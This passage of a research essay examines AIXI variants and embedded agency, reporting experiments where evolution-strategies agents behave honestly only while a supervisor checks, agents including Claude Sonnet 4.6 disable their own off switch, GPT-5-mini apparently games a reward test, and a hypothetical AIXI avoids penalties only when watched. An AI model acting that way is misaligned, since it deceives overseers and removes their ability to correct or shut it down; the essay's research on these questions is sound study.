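A designer can fix Q-learning by recording the commanded action instead of the action carried out. The modification of the action then becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning finds the same policies as evolution strategies. This fix is the practical counterpart of hardened AIXI. Langlois and Everitt note that it works only if the modification depends on the policy solely through the action it selects in the current state.

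### A supervisor who reads the policy

One of their experiments breaks this condition. An agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. Doing the task honestly earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either case. Before the agent does the real task, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in that simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3.

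| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Does the task honestly | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

All 100 training runs produced these policies. An agent that chose reality and was always honest would average 1.8, so evolution strategies scored highest by behaving well only when the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are safer here, despite their low scores, because the supervisor learns that the reward has a flaw when they get caught.

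Whether an agent should take a modification into account depends on what the modification is for. In a test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent heading for gold can drink whisky for a small reward, but its later moves are then mostly random. A DQN-style learner drank the whisky with the Q-learning update and avoided it with the Sarsa update. Langlois and Everitt ran a smaller version of this test and another in which the agent can disable its own off switch. Agents trained with Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky but left the switch alone, while those trained with Empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. An algorithm could pass both tests if the designer treated the effect of the whisky as part of the environment and the off switch as a modification to ignore.

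Language models can learn to avoid the whisky from very little experience. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in a version where the whisky was just an "item" worth 5 points. Taking it randomised 90% of later actions. Without feedback, both models took the item every time and averaged a reward of about 1. After reviewing the rewards from three attempts, they wrote themselves new instructions, went round the item and got about 44. But in the off-switch test, reviewing rewards didn't stop Claude Sonnet 4.6 from disabling the switch. It left the switch alone only when it also received warnings that an action had been dangerous.

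Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, report that four models nearly solved the whisky test without training. But one of them, GPT-5-mini, averaged 47.9, above the supposed maximum of about 45. It may have drunk the whisky and reached the gold anyway, so a high score on this test doesn't prove that a model avoided the whisky.

### What hardened AIXI still assumes

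Hardened AIXI is equivalent to AIXI in a different environment, so it keeps AIXI's planning method and definition of the best policy. It deals with faults that occur between the choice and the action, but its stored percepts still have to be accurate, and it has to reconstruct its past choices correctly. If radiation altered its record of what it saw in the room, it would reconstruct the wrong history. The corruption rule f also doesn't take the agent's program as an input, so it can't represent a supervisor who simulates what the agent would do elsewhere.

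The agent can learn that it has a body only by observing its own faults. A person who sees someone else suffer a brain injury can conclude that their own brain is vulnerable, but hardened AIXI might see many computers break without concluding that it runs on one. If its first serious fault destroys it, it cannot learn from that fault, so the engineers' early tampering is very important.

More computing power creates a different problem. A real machine's approximation of AIXI should improve as the machine gets faster. Suppose the warehouse robot compared ten routes last year and took the best, and after an upgrade it can compare fifty. When it reconstructs last year's decision, it may choose a different route from the one it saw itself take, and it would then regard its old choice as a corrupted action although nothing had gone wrong. Since these mismatches would become rarer after an upgrade,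 the robot might conclude that more computing power prevents faults and try to get more. Nobody has proved that it would, because the approximations may be unstable before they converge.

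## What happens when the agent also predicts its own actions?

Hardened AIXI recomputes its past choices, but its hypotheses still take every action as an input without assigning it a probability. The other main repair replaces AIXI's mixture of environments with a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts. Each hypothesis must then predict both, as a description of a world that runs the agent's program would. The agent's own action therefore becomes evidence about the world.

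### One turn with two environments

The earlier example of two environments shows the effect in a single turn. Environment A has weight 2/3 and gives a reward of 1 for going left. Environment B has weight 1/3 and gives a reward of 1 for going right. AIXI goes left, because the expected reward is 2/3 for left and 1/3 for right.

Now suppose the hypotheses also predict the action. Under A, the agent goes left with probability 1/20, and under B with probability 1/2. If it goes left, the new weight of A is

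(2/3 × 1/20) / (2/3 × 1/20 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 1/6

| Action | Weight of A afterwards | Weight of B afterwards | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Right | 19/24 | 5/24 | 5/24 |

Going left is strong evidence for B, where left earns nothing. Going right is evidence for A, where right earns nothing, but this evidence is weaker. B's weight only falls from 1/3 to 5/24, so right is now the better choice.

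Whether going right is sensible depends on where the action probabilities come from. Suppose A and B are two warehouses, and A's managers usually install a program that avoids left turns. Then the robot's turn carries information about which warehouse it is in. But if the probabilities come only from an arbitrary choice of prior, the robot gives up an action worth 2/3 for one worth 1/3. Critics of Jeffrey's theory make a similar objection to the smoker's decision to quit.

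The effect can fade with experience. Once all the hypotheses that still have much weight predict the same action, taking that action gives the agent almost no new information. The actions it never takes are a bigger problem, because its beliefs about them may depend on hypotheses that it has nearly ruled out.

### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to build such an agent is to apply AIXI's universal mixture to whole histories, including the agent's actions. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. They note that researchers had usually assumed it would fail, but nobody seemed to have analysed it in detail. Joint AIXI predicts each percept from the history and the latest action, then plans as AIXI does, assuming that it will choose the action with the highest expected return at every future turn. It uses its predictions of its own actions only to update the mixture's weights.

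Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on perhaps the simplest environment that responds to actions, in which the percept always copies the action, 0 or 1. AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes, because a short program describes the rule and that program's weight never falls. Every hypothesis in joint AIXI's class must also predict the actions, so none can consist of the copying rule alone. If no program predicts the actions well, none of these hypotheses fits the whole history well.

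For some infinite sequences of actions, the probability that the joint mixture assigns to the correct percept provably does not converge to 1. The probability it assigns to the whole sequence of percepts falls to 0 as the sequence grows, while the probability AIXI's mixture assigns to the same sequence stays above a fixed positive number.

Normalisation removes this failure. The mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, and normalising divides each by their sum. If the correct percept has probability 0.45 and the wrong one 0.05, normalising raises the correct one to 0.9. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised mixture learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever the actions are, as long as percepts keep arriving.

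Together, the two results show that in the copying environment, the mixture learns that the wrong percept is much less likely than the right one, but continues to assign substantial probability to no percept arriving at all. If missing probability represents death, joint AIXI can keep predicting a risk of death in an environment that only repeats its actions.

It is unknown whether joint AIXI would ever produce one of the harmful sequences. An ordinary program could not, because the sequences must be incomputable, but joint AIXI's choices are incomputable too. The proof treats the actions as if an adversary had picked them. Wyeth and Hutter think normalisation is unlikely to work in random environments as well, but this is an open problem.

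They also describe a mixture that weights each joint hypothesis only by how well it predicts percepts, given the actions. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives the percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's mixture does, so it cannot fail in the copying environment. But this weighting no longer uses actions as evidence, and using them that way was the purpose of the joint distribution.

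### Self-AIXI

An agent can also predict its own actions without treating them as evidence about its environment. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent, Self-AIXI, that updates its mixture over environments only on percepts and its mixture over policies only on actions. In the one-turn example, choosing left would leave Self-AIXI's weight on A at 2/3, so it would go left.

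Catt and colleagues wanted to avoid wasted computation rather than to describe an embedded agent. AIXI searches through all possible futures at every turn, then throws the work away and starts again. Game-playing programs such as MuZero save some of this work by training a neural network to predict the moves that their search recommends. Self-AIXI goes further and replaces the search with the rule

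aₜ = arg max(a) Q(h, a)

Here Q(h, a) is the reward the agent expects if it takes action a after history h and from then on behaves as its policy mixture predicts. The agent therefore plans only one action and predicts the rest.

The action the agent picks is always at least as good, by its own estimate, as the behaviour it predicted. That action then enters the history, the policy mixture learns to predict such improvements, and the agent's next choice improves on them. Meulemans and colleagues describe the same process for agents that plan k turns ahead. Once such an agent has learned to predict its own k-turn planning, planning another k turns works like planning 2k turns.

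Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, as measured under AIXI's own mixture of environments. The proof needs two assumptions, one of which is that Self-AIXI's policy belongs to the class of policies it uses to predict its own actions. They leave open which interesting classes meet this requirement.

The other assumption, which Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy", concerns actions the agent doesn't take. It limits how much such actions can widen the gap between the best achievable value and the value of the behaviour the agent predicts for itself. On average, the gap after the worst possible action must be less than 1/γ times the gap after the agent's usual actions. With a discount rate γ of 0.9, it can be at most about 11% larger. They conjecture that this holds except in exotic cases. Wyeth objects that it essentially assumes the conclusion.

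In an experiment comparing simple approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI, the Self-AIXI version performed better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

### Oracles for programs that use oracles

AIXI, joint AIXI and Self-AIXI are all harder to compute than their hypotheses, so each agent's hypothesis class leaves out the worlds that contain that agent. Adding the missing world to the class doesn't help, because the larger class produces a different agent, and the world that contains this new agent may also be missing.

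In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle as a way round this. It is an idealised device that answers questions of the form "does this program, given this input, produce this output with probability greater than p?", where the program may itself use the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

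The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that queries the oracle about whether it will output "left" with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs "left" only if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output "left", and if it always answered no, the program would always output "left", so the oracle would be wrong either way. But if the oracle answers yes at random half the time, the program outputs "left" with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to give either answer in that case.

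An agent can use the oracle to predict a program's output without running the program. This avoids the regress in which one agent simulates another that is simulating the first. Each question to the oracle halves the range in which a probability can lie, so ten questions narrow it to a range 1/1024 wide. The agent can compare the values of its own actions in a similar way, and acts at random when they are tied.

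The agent can therefore choose the best action using only what its hypotheses also have. Reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses are programs with access to the oracle, is no harder to compute than its environments. Its hypothesis class now includes an environment that passes the agent's actions to a second reflective AIXI and returns the replies, so the problem is realizable. Game theorists call this requirement a "grain of truth", and meeting it for large classes of strategies had been an open problem since 1993.

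If a program might run forever without an output, the oracle also assigns the leftover probability to the possible outputs. Each hypothesis's output probabilities then always add up to 1, so the agent can't represent its death as a missing percept. A designer who wanted the agent to consider death would have to include a percept or state that represents death.

Wyeth and colleagues extend the theory in several ways:

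- Some reflective oracles are limit computable, even when programs have more than two possible outputs.
- Agents that plan optimally and play a known game repeatedly end up playing almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, provided that the game is computable.
- Agents that use Thompson sampling reach nearly best responses in any computable game, even if they start without knowing the rules or that other players exist.
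- There is a class of policies that contains Self-AIXI's own policy, which supplies one of the two assumptions in its convergence proof. The off-policy condition remains unproved.

Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective AIXI as an excellent and perhaps underrated approach to embeddedness, partly because the original AIXI may not be limit computable. But they point out that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to its own program.

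A more basic difficulty is that all the players must use the same oracle. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor, and each keeps left if it predicts that the other will keep left, and otherwise keeps right. One reflective oracle predicts that both will keep left, and another predicts that both will keep right. Each prediction comes true if both robots use that oracle, but robots with different oracles would predict each other wrongly. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that separate people or machines share an oracle. The assumption is more reasonable for an agent that uses one oracle to predict both itself and its environment.

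### Universes that contain the agent

Reflective AIXI can predict other agents like itself, but it still treats its own actions as inputs. Meulemans and colleagues also make agents predictable to one another, but have each agent predict its own actions too. Each hypothesis, which they call a universe, is a joint probability distribution over the agent's actions and percepts. An embedded Bayesian agent has a mixture of universes and updates their weights after every action and percept. To make this work for all computable universes, Meulemans and colleagues use either reflective oracles or a new reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can query.

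These agents differ from AIXI only if their beliefs link the policy to the environment. Meulemans and colleagues measure the link within a universe as

log₂ [w(universe) / (w(policy) × w(environment))]

In the one-turn example, the universe in which the agent rarely goes left and the environment is A has weight 2/3. If the policy and the environment were independent, it would have weight 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The ratio of these weights is 1.5, so the link is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits. With independent beliefs, the agent would learn about its policy from going left, but not about the environment. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded agent with such beliefs behaves like an ordinary one.

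They argue that a preference for simple hypotheses produces such links automatically. A universe with two copies of one program takes about half as many bits to describe as a universe with two unrelated programs of the same length. The agent therefore starts with some expectation that other agents resemble it, and treats its own choices as evidence about their choices.

This matters in games between similar agents, such as the prisoner's dilemma between copies. In one of their examples, two identical agents play it repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The agents don't know that they are copies. Each assigns a prior probability α to being copies and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is drawn independently from the same prior.

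If the other player is a copy, cooperating is better by 2 − 1 = 1. If it is independent, defecting is better by 1. An agent should therefore cooperate once it thinks a copy is more likely than not. Let m be the prior probability that a random policy would have defected in every round so far. After a run of mutual defection, the copy hypothesis has a weight proportional to α × m, because only one policy had to be drawn. The alternative has a weight proportional to (1 − α) × m². Cooperating is better when

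α > m / (1 + m)

The table shows how the threshold falls for one possible prior:

| Rounds of mutual defection | m | α must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| No limit | 0.25 | 0.2 |

If α is 0.3, both agents defect twice and then cooperate forever, but if α is 0.15, they always defect. The prior alone can therefore determine whether the agents cooperate. When α is too low, they keep defecting however often their actions match.

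Meulemans and colleagues describe both outcomes as subjective embedded equilibria, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how the other agents' choices are linked to its own, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. They prove that embedded Bayesian agents get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in repeated games, as long as the true universe is among the agents' hypotheses and they give every possible history some probability. In a non-subjective embedded equilibrium, the agents also know each other's policies and agree on what any change of policy would imply about the others.

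In the limit, however, the agents face the 0/0 problem that Demski and Garrabrant described, because an agent that is certain to cooperate has no defined forecast of what would happen if it defected. Meulemans and colleagues define this forecast using a sequence of beliefs that approach certainty. In each belief, both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. However small ε gets, if one player defects, the other does too, so cooperating is better.

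But other series also converge to certain mutual cooperation. If ε is instead the probability that this agent defects while the other cooperates, defecting earns 3, so cooperating is no longer the best choice. Nothing the agents observe can show which series is right, so an embedded agent needs an extra assumption to choose between them. A Cartesian agent doesn't need one because its model already specifies what happens if it defects.

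Outside simple repeated games, the agents also have to learn their rewards, and a dogmatic prior can make them stop exploring too early, as it can with AIXI.

### Sink or swim

Wyeth combines reflective oracles, a joint distribution and Self-AIXI's one-step planning in an agent called self-reflective AIXI. Wyeth chose one-step planning because an agent that plans all its future actions assumes that it will carry them out, whereas self-reflective AIXI predicts its later actions from experience.

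This helps in the radioactive room with the leaking valve. If radiation swaps the robot's commands 40% of the time, self-reflective AIXI can learn that it often opens the valve when it goes in, so it stays outside without having to recompute its past choices. If radiation swaps 90% of the commands, hardened AIXI learns to enter and command "open". Self-reflective AIXI would command "close", because it always selects the action that would be best if the robot carried it out. It therefore stays outside and misses the reward.

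An example that Wyeth credits to a researcher known as Diffractor shows the drawback of this caution. An agent on an island wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. The best policy is to jump in and swim.

Suppose staying is worth 0.8, reaching the other island 1 and drowning 0, and ignore the short delay. If s is the probability that the agent expects to swim after jumping, jumping is worth

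s × 1 + (1 − s) × 0 = s

If s is 0.5, the agent stays where it is. If it jumped, it would compare swimming with sinking and choose to swim, but it never observes this because it never jumps. AIXI would jump if it knew the same facts about the water, because its plan assumes it will take the better of the two later actions instead of predicting which one it will take.

The case also violates the condition in the Self-AIXI proof. The agent falls 0.2 short of the best achievable value on land, while its predicted behaviour in the water falls 0.5 short, two and a half times as much.

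Wyeth tried to replace that condition with a clearer one. Wyeth proposed a theorem that an agent in a deterministic environment will act almost optimally if it gives a high enough weight to the hypothesis that it will keep choosing by its own rule. Wyeth has since marked the theorem "currently broken" because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. A "cooperative" oracle might allow a repair, but Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

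The island example shows how such an underestimate can arise. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it follows its own rule, and that the rule tells it to stay. When it considers jumping, it has to set that hypothesis aside, because the rule gives jumping a probability of 0. Its confidence in the rule then doesn't help, and its forecast depends entirely on the remaining 1%, which may well include hypotheses in which it sinks.

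Although Self-reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI are defined differently, Wyeth shows that when both use a reflective oracle, the probabilities they assign to any history differ by at most a constant factor. An agent that starts with separate beliefs about itself and its environment can roughly learn that the two are linked, and an agent that starts with joint beliefs can learn that they aren't. The prior still matters for early choices and for actions the agent never tries, as in the prisoner's dilemma and on the island.

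### What each repair keeps and loses

A counterfactual here is a statement about what would follow from an action that the agent doesn't take.

| Agent | Defined counterfactuals | Planning ahead | Convergence | Computability | Robustness to action corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened AIXI | Yes | Full | Does as well as AIXI would if the fault were part of the environment | No easier than AIXI | Learns about faults between choice and action |
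| Joint AIXI | Yes, but the action counts as evidence | Full | Learns deterministic environments after normalisation, otherwise open | Its own choices are too hard for its hypotheses | Assumes control of later actions |
| Self-AIXI | Yes | One step, then self-prediction | Matches AIXI if the off-policy condition holds | Incomputable, but limit computable with a suitable reflective oracle | Can learn to expect faults in later actions |
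| Reflective AIXI | Yes | Full | Predictions become accurate, with nearly Nash play in known repeated games | Limit computable with a suitable oracle | Assumes control of later actions |
| Embedded Bayesian agent with full planning | Only with an extra assumption when an action has probability 0 | Full | Approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium in repeated games | Needs a reflective oracle or a similar device | Assumes control of later actions |
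| Self-reflective AIXI | Yes, but unreliable for actions it never takes | One step, then self-prediction | Predictions become accurate, but nobody has proved that its actions become optimal | Limit computable with a suitable oracle | Learns to avoid faults, but doesn't compensate for swapped commands |

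## Is the separation a fatal flaw in AIXI?

Hutter and Wyeth think that AIXI needs only modest repairs before it can guide work on embedded agents. Their critics think the fault lies in how AIXI forms hypotheses, so more data and computing power would not correct it.

### The argument in four steps

The critics' argument runs as follows:

1. The physical world computes every real agent. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the mushroom and the anvil, which act on the thinking itself.
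2. AIXI has no hypothesis that describes such a world. Demski and Garrabrant put this down to AIXI being uncomputable while its hypotheses are computable, as if it consisted of more powerful stuff than its environment.
3. A machine that approximates AIXI has the same gap, as Soares argues.
4. The machine will therefore misjudge events that threaten its own hardware. Rob Bensinger defends this step in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue from 2014 that draws on Yudkowsky's arguments. Bensinger's opponent in it is Xia, a fictional supporter of AIXI.

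Step 3 is needed because AIXI itself has no hardware to lose. Soares imagines a predictor that considers only programs of up to *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per turn. The predictor has to run all of these programs, so it takes more than *t* steps per turn itself, and so does any world that contains it. It therefore gives probability zero to its own existence. A faster computer doesn't help, because raising *t* also raises the predictor's own running time. (The argument fits AIXItl less exactly, since AIXItl's proofs refer to the unrestricted mixture.)

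Soares gives an example of step 4 in the discussion of *Failures of an embodied AIXI*. AIXItl might notice that the contents of a memory chip match its own calculations. But it wouldn't expect a change in the chip to change the calculations, so it wouldn't pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting them.

### Can AIXI learn that it has hardware?

Xia first replies that AIXI only lacks information. Designers could give AIXItl a scanner that reports the states of its transistors as percepts, and AIXItl would learn how its hardware relates to its calculations. Bensinger answers that predicting a scanner's readings differs from expecting damage to change one's future choices. The formula for those choices assumes that AIXI will always keep learning from an intact memory.

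One commenter on *Failures of an embodied AIXI* defended AIXI at length, then noticed the boundary while writing out an example. Suppose AIXI has a program that accurately simulates physics, including the robot that runs AIXI. To evaluate an action, AIXI feeds it into the simulation as a voltage on the robot's output wire. If a laser sliced the simulated robot in half, separating the input wire from the output wire, the chosen action would still appear on the output wire.

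However, not every program in the hypothesis class works like this. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* points out that some programs ignore all of AIXI's actions after a certain event. Such a program could give a reward of 0 forever once the robot is crushed. In *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, Wyeth adds that Bensinger overlooked programs that stop producing percepts without halting. So AIXI can predict the consequences of its destruction correctly even though none of its hypotheses describes the hardware as computing AIXI. Step 4 doesn't follow from step 2 alone, because the critics also need to show that AIXI gives these programs too little weight.

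Bensinger argues that it does. To predict that percepts or rewards will end when the robot breaks, a program needs a rule that has never applied in the robot's history. A shorter program without that rule could fit the same history and predict that they will continue. Suppose the extra rule takes 10 bits, and the warehouse robot expects a value of 8 if it stays on the loading dock. Programs that predict a fatal fall then have about a thousandth of the total weight, and the robot would drive off the edge for any expected gain above about 0.008.

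But the rule might not be extra. Another commenter imagines one AIXI running on machines in several cities that share their data. Whenever something destroys a machine, the agent loses its camera and motors in that city. After a few losses, the shortest program might well be a general rule connecting the machines to the agent's influence, and this rule would also cover the last machine. Neither side has proved which kind of program AIXI would favor in a realistic case.

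Paul Christiano had the opposite worry, which Wyeth also discusses. An AIXI that learned enough physics might conclude that its computer already explains its actions, so its choices have no effect. It would then base its choices only on strange situations in which they did have an effect. Wyeth's first reply is the one already given for hardened AIXI, that treating the choices as inputs explains the actions better than physics does. The second is that even if AIXI gave a probability of 0.99 to its choices having no effect, that possibility would add the same amount to the value of every action, so the other 0.01 would determine the ranking. This doesn't fully answer Christiano, who worried about which situations would make up that 0.01.

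### Hutter's analogy with the soul

According to Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. People historically believed in a soul separate from the body, and they mostly got along fine. The analogy is an objection to step 4, since it suggests that a false theory of oneself need not lead to bad decisions.

A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* reports another reply from a conversation with Hutter, that AIXI would form a model of its body by watching itself through its own camera, much as people can see their own hand as they write. By this account, AIXI would learn about all of its hardware except perhaps the part that produces and stores its actions, which is the part that most worries the critics.

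The analogy with people is also weaker than it looks. Other commenters observe that people who believe in an afterlife still wear helmets and go to hospital when they are ill. Their caution evidently doesn't depend on their theory of the soul. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes brains as organised mainly to control a body, with prediction as a by-product. A person can therefore pull a hand out of a fire whatever they believe about the soul. AIXI has no older control mechanism, because the formula that contains the dualism also determines all of its choices.

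Wyeth suggests that evolution must have fixed the problem in humans, for example with pain, though not very thoroughly. People who feel no pain show how much this fix matters. Some have gone blind after poking themselves in the eye, lost a leg after walking too long on a damaged foot, or died jumping off a roof to impress their friends.

These injuries count against Hutter's analogy, because they suggest that pain is what kept dualists safe. But they also weaken Bensinger's case. He takes the fact that humans don't drop anvils on their heads as a sign that a reasoner can do better by understanding its place in the world. People who can't feel pain can understand as well as anyone that they have bodies, and they still injure themselves.

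### Could trainers teach AIXI to be careful?

If pain protects people, designers could give AIXI something similar. Xia suggests that a human trainer should lower AIXI's reward a little whenever it approaches a cliff. AIXI is extremely good at finding patterns, so after eight dangers it should recognise a ninth. Bensinger has three objections:

- AIXI would learn to fear only the dangers that its trainers notice.
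- It would learn to expect small, temporary penalties, and might accept one to find out whether there is a large reward at the bottom of the cliff.
- It might notice that penalties come only when a hand is near the button, and go to the edge when nobody is there.

Sensors in the robot's body could send the penalties instead, as Wyeth has proposed. This deals with the third objection, but the robot could still walk into a hazard that its sensors don't detect. Wyeth thinks a pain-like signal would be wise, and that without one, engineers would have to protect AIXI while it learned enough to protect itself.

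One parent commented on the dialogue that their children would already have made this kind of mistake without precautions and constant monitoring. Bensinger agreed, and added that the criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI began without a conception of death but eventually arrived at one. So Bensinger doesn't expect an inexperienced AIXI to be safe on its own, and the disagreement is about whether it could ever acquire that conception.

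### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Some defenders of AIXI see the dispute as an example of a more general difficulty, which is that no agent can learn from a mistake that destroys it. Roughly, an environment is ergodic if an agent can always recover from its mistakes. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter point out in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that many leading reinforcement learning algorithms assume an ergodic environment. A commenter on *Failures of an embodied AIXI* recalls that Hutter's original proof of AIXI's optimality needed the same assumption. If an environment allows unrecoverable mistakes, every learner needs either prior knowledge or supervision, whatever it believes about its own hardware.

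Bensinger accepts that AIXI can't be blamed for missing data, but he distinguishes this from having a bad prior. More experience supplies the missing data but may never correct a bad prior. Suppose the warehouse robot has watched ten identical robots drive off the loading dock and stop working. A person in its position would expect the same thing to happen to them if they drove off.

One commenter asked whether two identical AIXI-like agents could learn to recognise each other using cameras and mirrors. Another replied that a twin's destruction wouldn't end AIXI's own percepts, so AIXI would treat it as just another observation. The first commenter then proposed connecting a group of AIXItls with cables so that they could read one another's percepts. If an anvil crushed one robot, the others would see its percepts turn to garbage and might conclude that they should avoid anvils. Whether or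 not this would work, the robot on the loading dock has the relevant data. If it still drove off the dock, the general difficulty of learning from irreversible mistakes would not excuse the failure.

### How true does an idealisation have to be?

AIXI's supporters can say that an ideal agent doesn't have to be realistic, just as physicists learn a lot from frictionless planes. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), responds that the assumptions that make AIXI impossible to run also make it too different from real agents. The essay doesn't object to AIXI merely because nobody can run it, and its own answers wouldn't have to be runnable either. AIXI succeeds by updating over a hypothesis class that contains the world. A real agent needs more than a rough version of this, because it also has to solve problems that AIXI never faces.

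This answer is stronger for some tasks than for others. An engineer planning a robot's route can assume a frictionless floor and add friction later. The Cartesian boundary similarly leaves out little that matters for a robot fetching parcels, but it leaves out most of the problem for a machine redesigning its own processor.

Wyeth thinks that the philosophical problems with AIXI are generally overstated and that theories of embedded agency should build on AIXI. *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* originally promised to rebut nearly all of them, which Wyeth now calls a drastic overstatement. The current version describes many of the criticisms as roughly correct but insufficiently formal. Wyeth still thinks that a very small modification of AIXI may be enough, and points out that the standard training of language models doesn't address embeddedness either.

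Wyeth also doubts it matters much whether AIXItl can bargain with a robot that reads its code. The closest human equivalent would be a doctor who treats a patient only if a brain scan shows a certain pattern. Most patients would fail, because they can't directly control their neurons. They could only choose what to think about, and a designer could give an approximation of AIXI the same ability.

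In 2025, Wyeth conceded that the theory of AIXI can't directly address the problems of limited computing power. AIXI never needs a calculator or a scratchpad, so its theory can't explain when an agent should use one. Wyeth had tried to imagine an AIXI that sends a few bits of advice to a weaker reasoner, but concluded that AIXI's computing power left little worth studying.

This leaves the problems that don't seem to depend on computing limits, such as side channels that corrupt the agent's program. Wyeth studies these by asking how an embedded agent with unlimited computing power should act. But any agent inside a computationally limited world must be limited too, so Wyeth admits that the result could be a "theory of nothing".

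### Bennett's charge against software

The critics so far object that AIXI's hypotheses leave out AIXI itself. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) instead objects to the idea that software can be intelligent by itself, because what a program does depends on the interpreter that runs it. Bennett calls the separation of program and interpreter "computational dualism" and compares the interpreter to Descartes' pineal gland.

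In Bennett's informal notation, f₁ is the software, f₂ the interpreter and f₃ the world in which the agent pursues its goals. Success depends on

f₃(f₂(f₁))

so a claim that f₁ is optimal means little until someone specifies f₂. Bennett's main evidence is the finding by Leike and Hutter that AIXI gets the highest intelligence score only if the test uses the same universal machine. Bennett concludes that claims about AIXI's optimal intelligence are subjective.

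Leike and Hutter's result supports this conclusion, but it concerns the agent's prior. The universal machine in their proofs sets the weights of the hypotheses and is separate from the chip that runs the agent. Engineers could change either the prior or the chip without changing the other. Hardware can also affect performance, as in the Heating Up game, but that is a separate problem.

Bennett's alternative makes the agent part of the environment from the start. It represents each fact as the set of possible environment states in which that fact is true. A vocabulary is a finite set of facts, which could be all the facts a particular computer can represent. A task is a set of inputs and the correct outputs, and a policy is a statement that limits how to complete the inputs.

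When several policies fit the same examples, Bennett's learner chooses the weakest, meaning the one that leaves the most completions open. If a vocabulary has ten facts that can all be true together, a policy that fixes three of them leaves 2⁷ = 128 completions, while one that fixes five leaves 2⁵ = 32. Unlike AIXI's measure of simplicity, which depends on the language used for descriptions, weakness depends on what a policy permits. Bennett reports a proof that no other rule learns from fewer examples, and experiments in which weak policies generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of simple ones.

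The proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett defends this on the grounds that the environment doesn't favor some goals over others, but the assumption is still a choice of prior. The number of completions also depends on which facts are in the vocabulary, so Bennett then looks for a limit on intelligence that doesn't depend on any particular vocabulary.

### Fatal to what?

People use AIXI in at least three ways, and a flaw that is fatal to one use may be harmless to another.

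AIXI's first use is to define ideal behaviour. Steps 3 and 4 of the critics' argument don't apply to this use, because the ideal agent has no hardware. The stronger objections are Bennett's charge and Leike and Hutter's results, which they say undermine "all existing optimality properties for AIXI". Wyeth finds the dependence on a universal machine natural, since any prior contains some knowledge, and adds that people can correct AIXI's misconceptions by giving it a suitable history as data. This is a reasonable defence of AIXI as a good agent, but it means giving up the claim that there is one objective ideal.

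Soares also objects that the intelligence score is undefined when the world doesn't divide cleanly into agent and environment. Orseau and Ring's measure covers such worlds, but Soares notes that it requires designers to supply a probability distribution that already describes their beliefs about the world. Wyeth objects that when the environment responds to the agent's code as well as its policy, the designer is really building a tool for a particular task. The separation therefore restricts AIXI's definition to worlds with a boundary, and there is no agreed definition for worlds without one.

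The critics' case is strongest against using AIXI as a blueprint for a machine. Soares draws the fairly modest conclusion that building a general intelligence takes more than building better and better approximations of AIXI. Wyeth's concession about computing power supports this. Wyeth also agrees that AIXI is not a model of self-improvement, because an optimal agent has no need to improve.

Bensinger adds that a true AIXI outside the world, building computable agents to work inside it, would soon learn not to make them Cartesian. If so, AIXI would reject its own design as a blueprint for those agents. Hardened AIXI is a partial answer, since it can learn about faults in its hardware, but it doesn't help with limited computing power. Wyeth sees a possible benefit in the weakness of Cartesian agents. If self-improvement turned out to require dealing with embeddedness, engineers might be able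 to build useful systems that can't improve themselves.

The third use of AIXI is as a starting point for theory, and the two sides disagree less about this use than their arguments suggest. Demski and Garrabrant treat AIXI as both an inspiration and a foil, because they want to understand embedded agents as well as AIXI lets them understand agents that are separate from their environment. The separation would be fatal to this use only if theorists had a better starting point.

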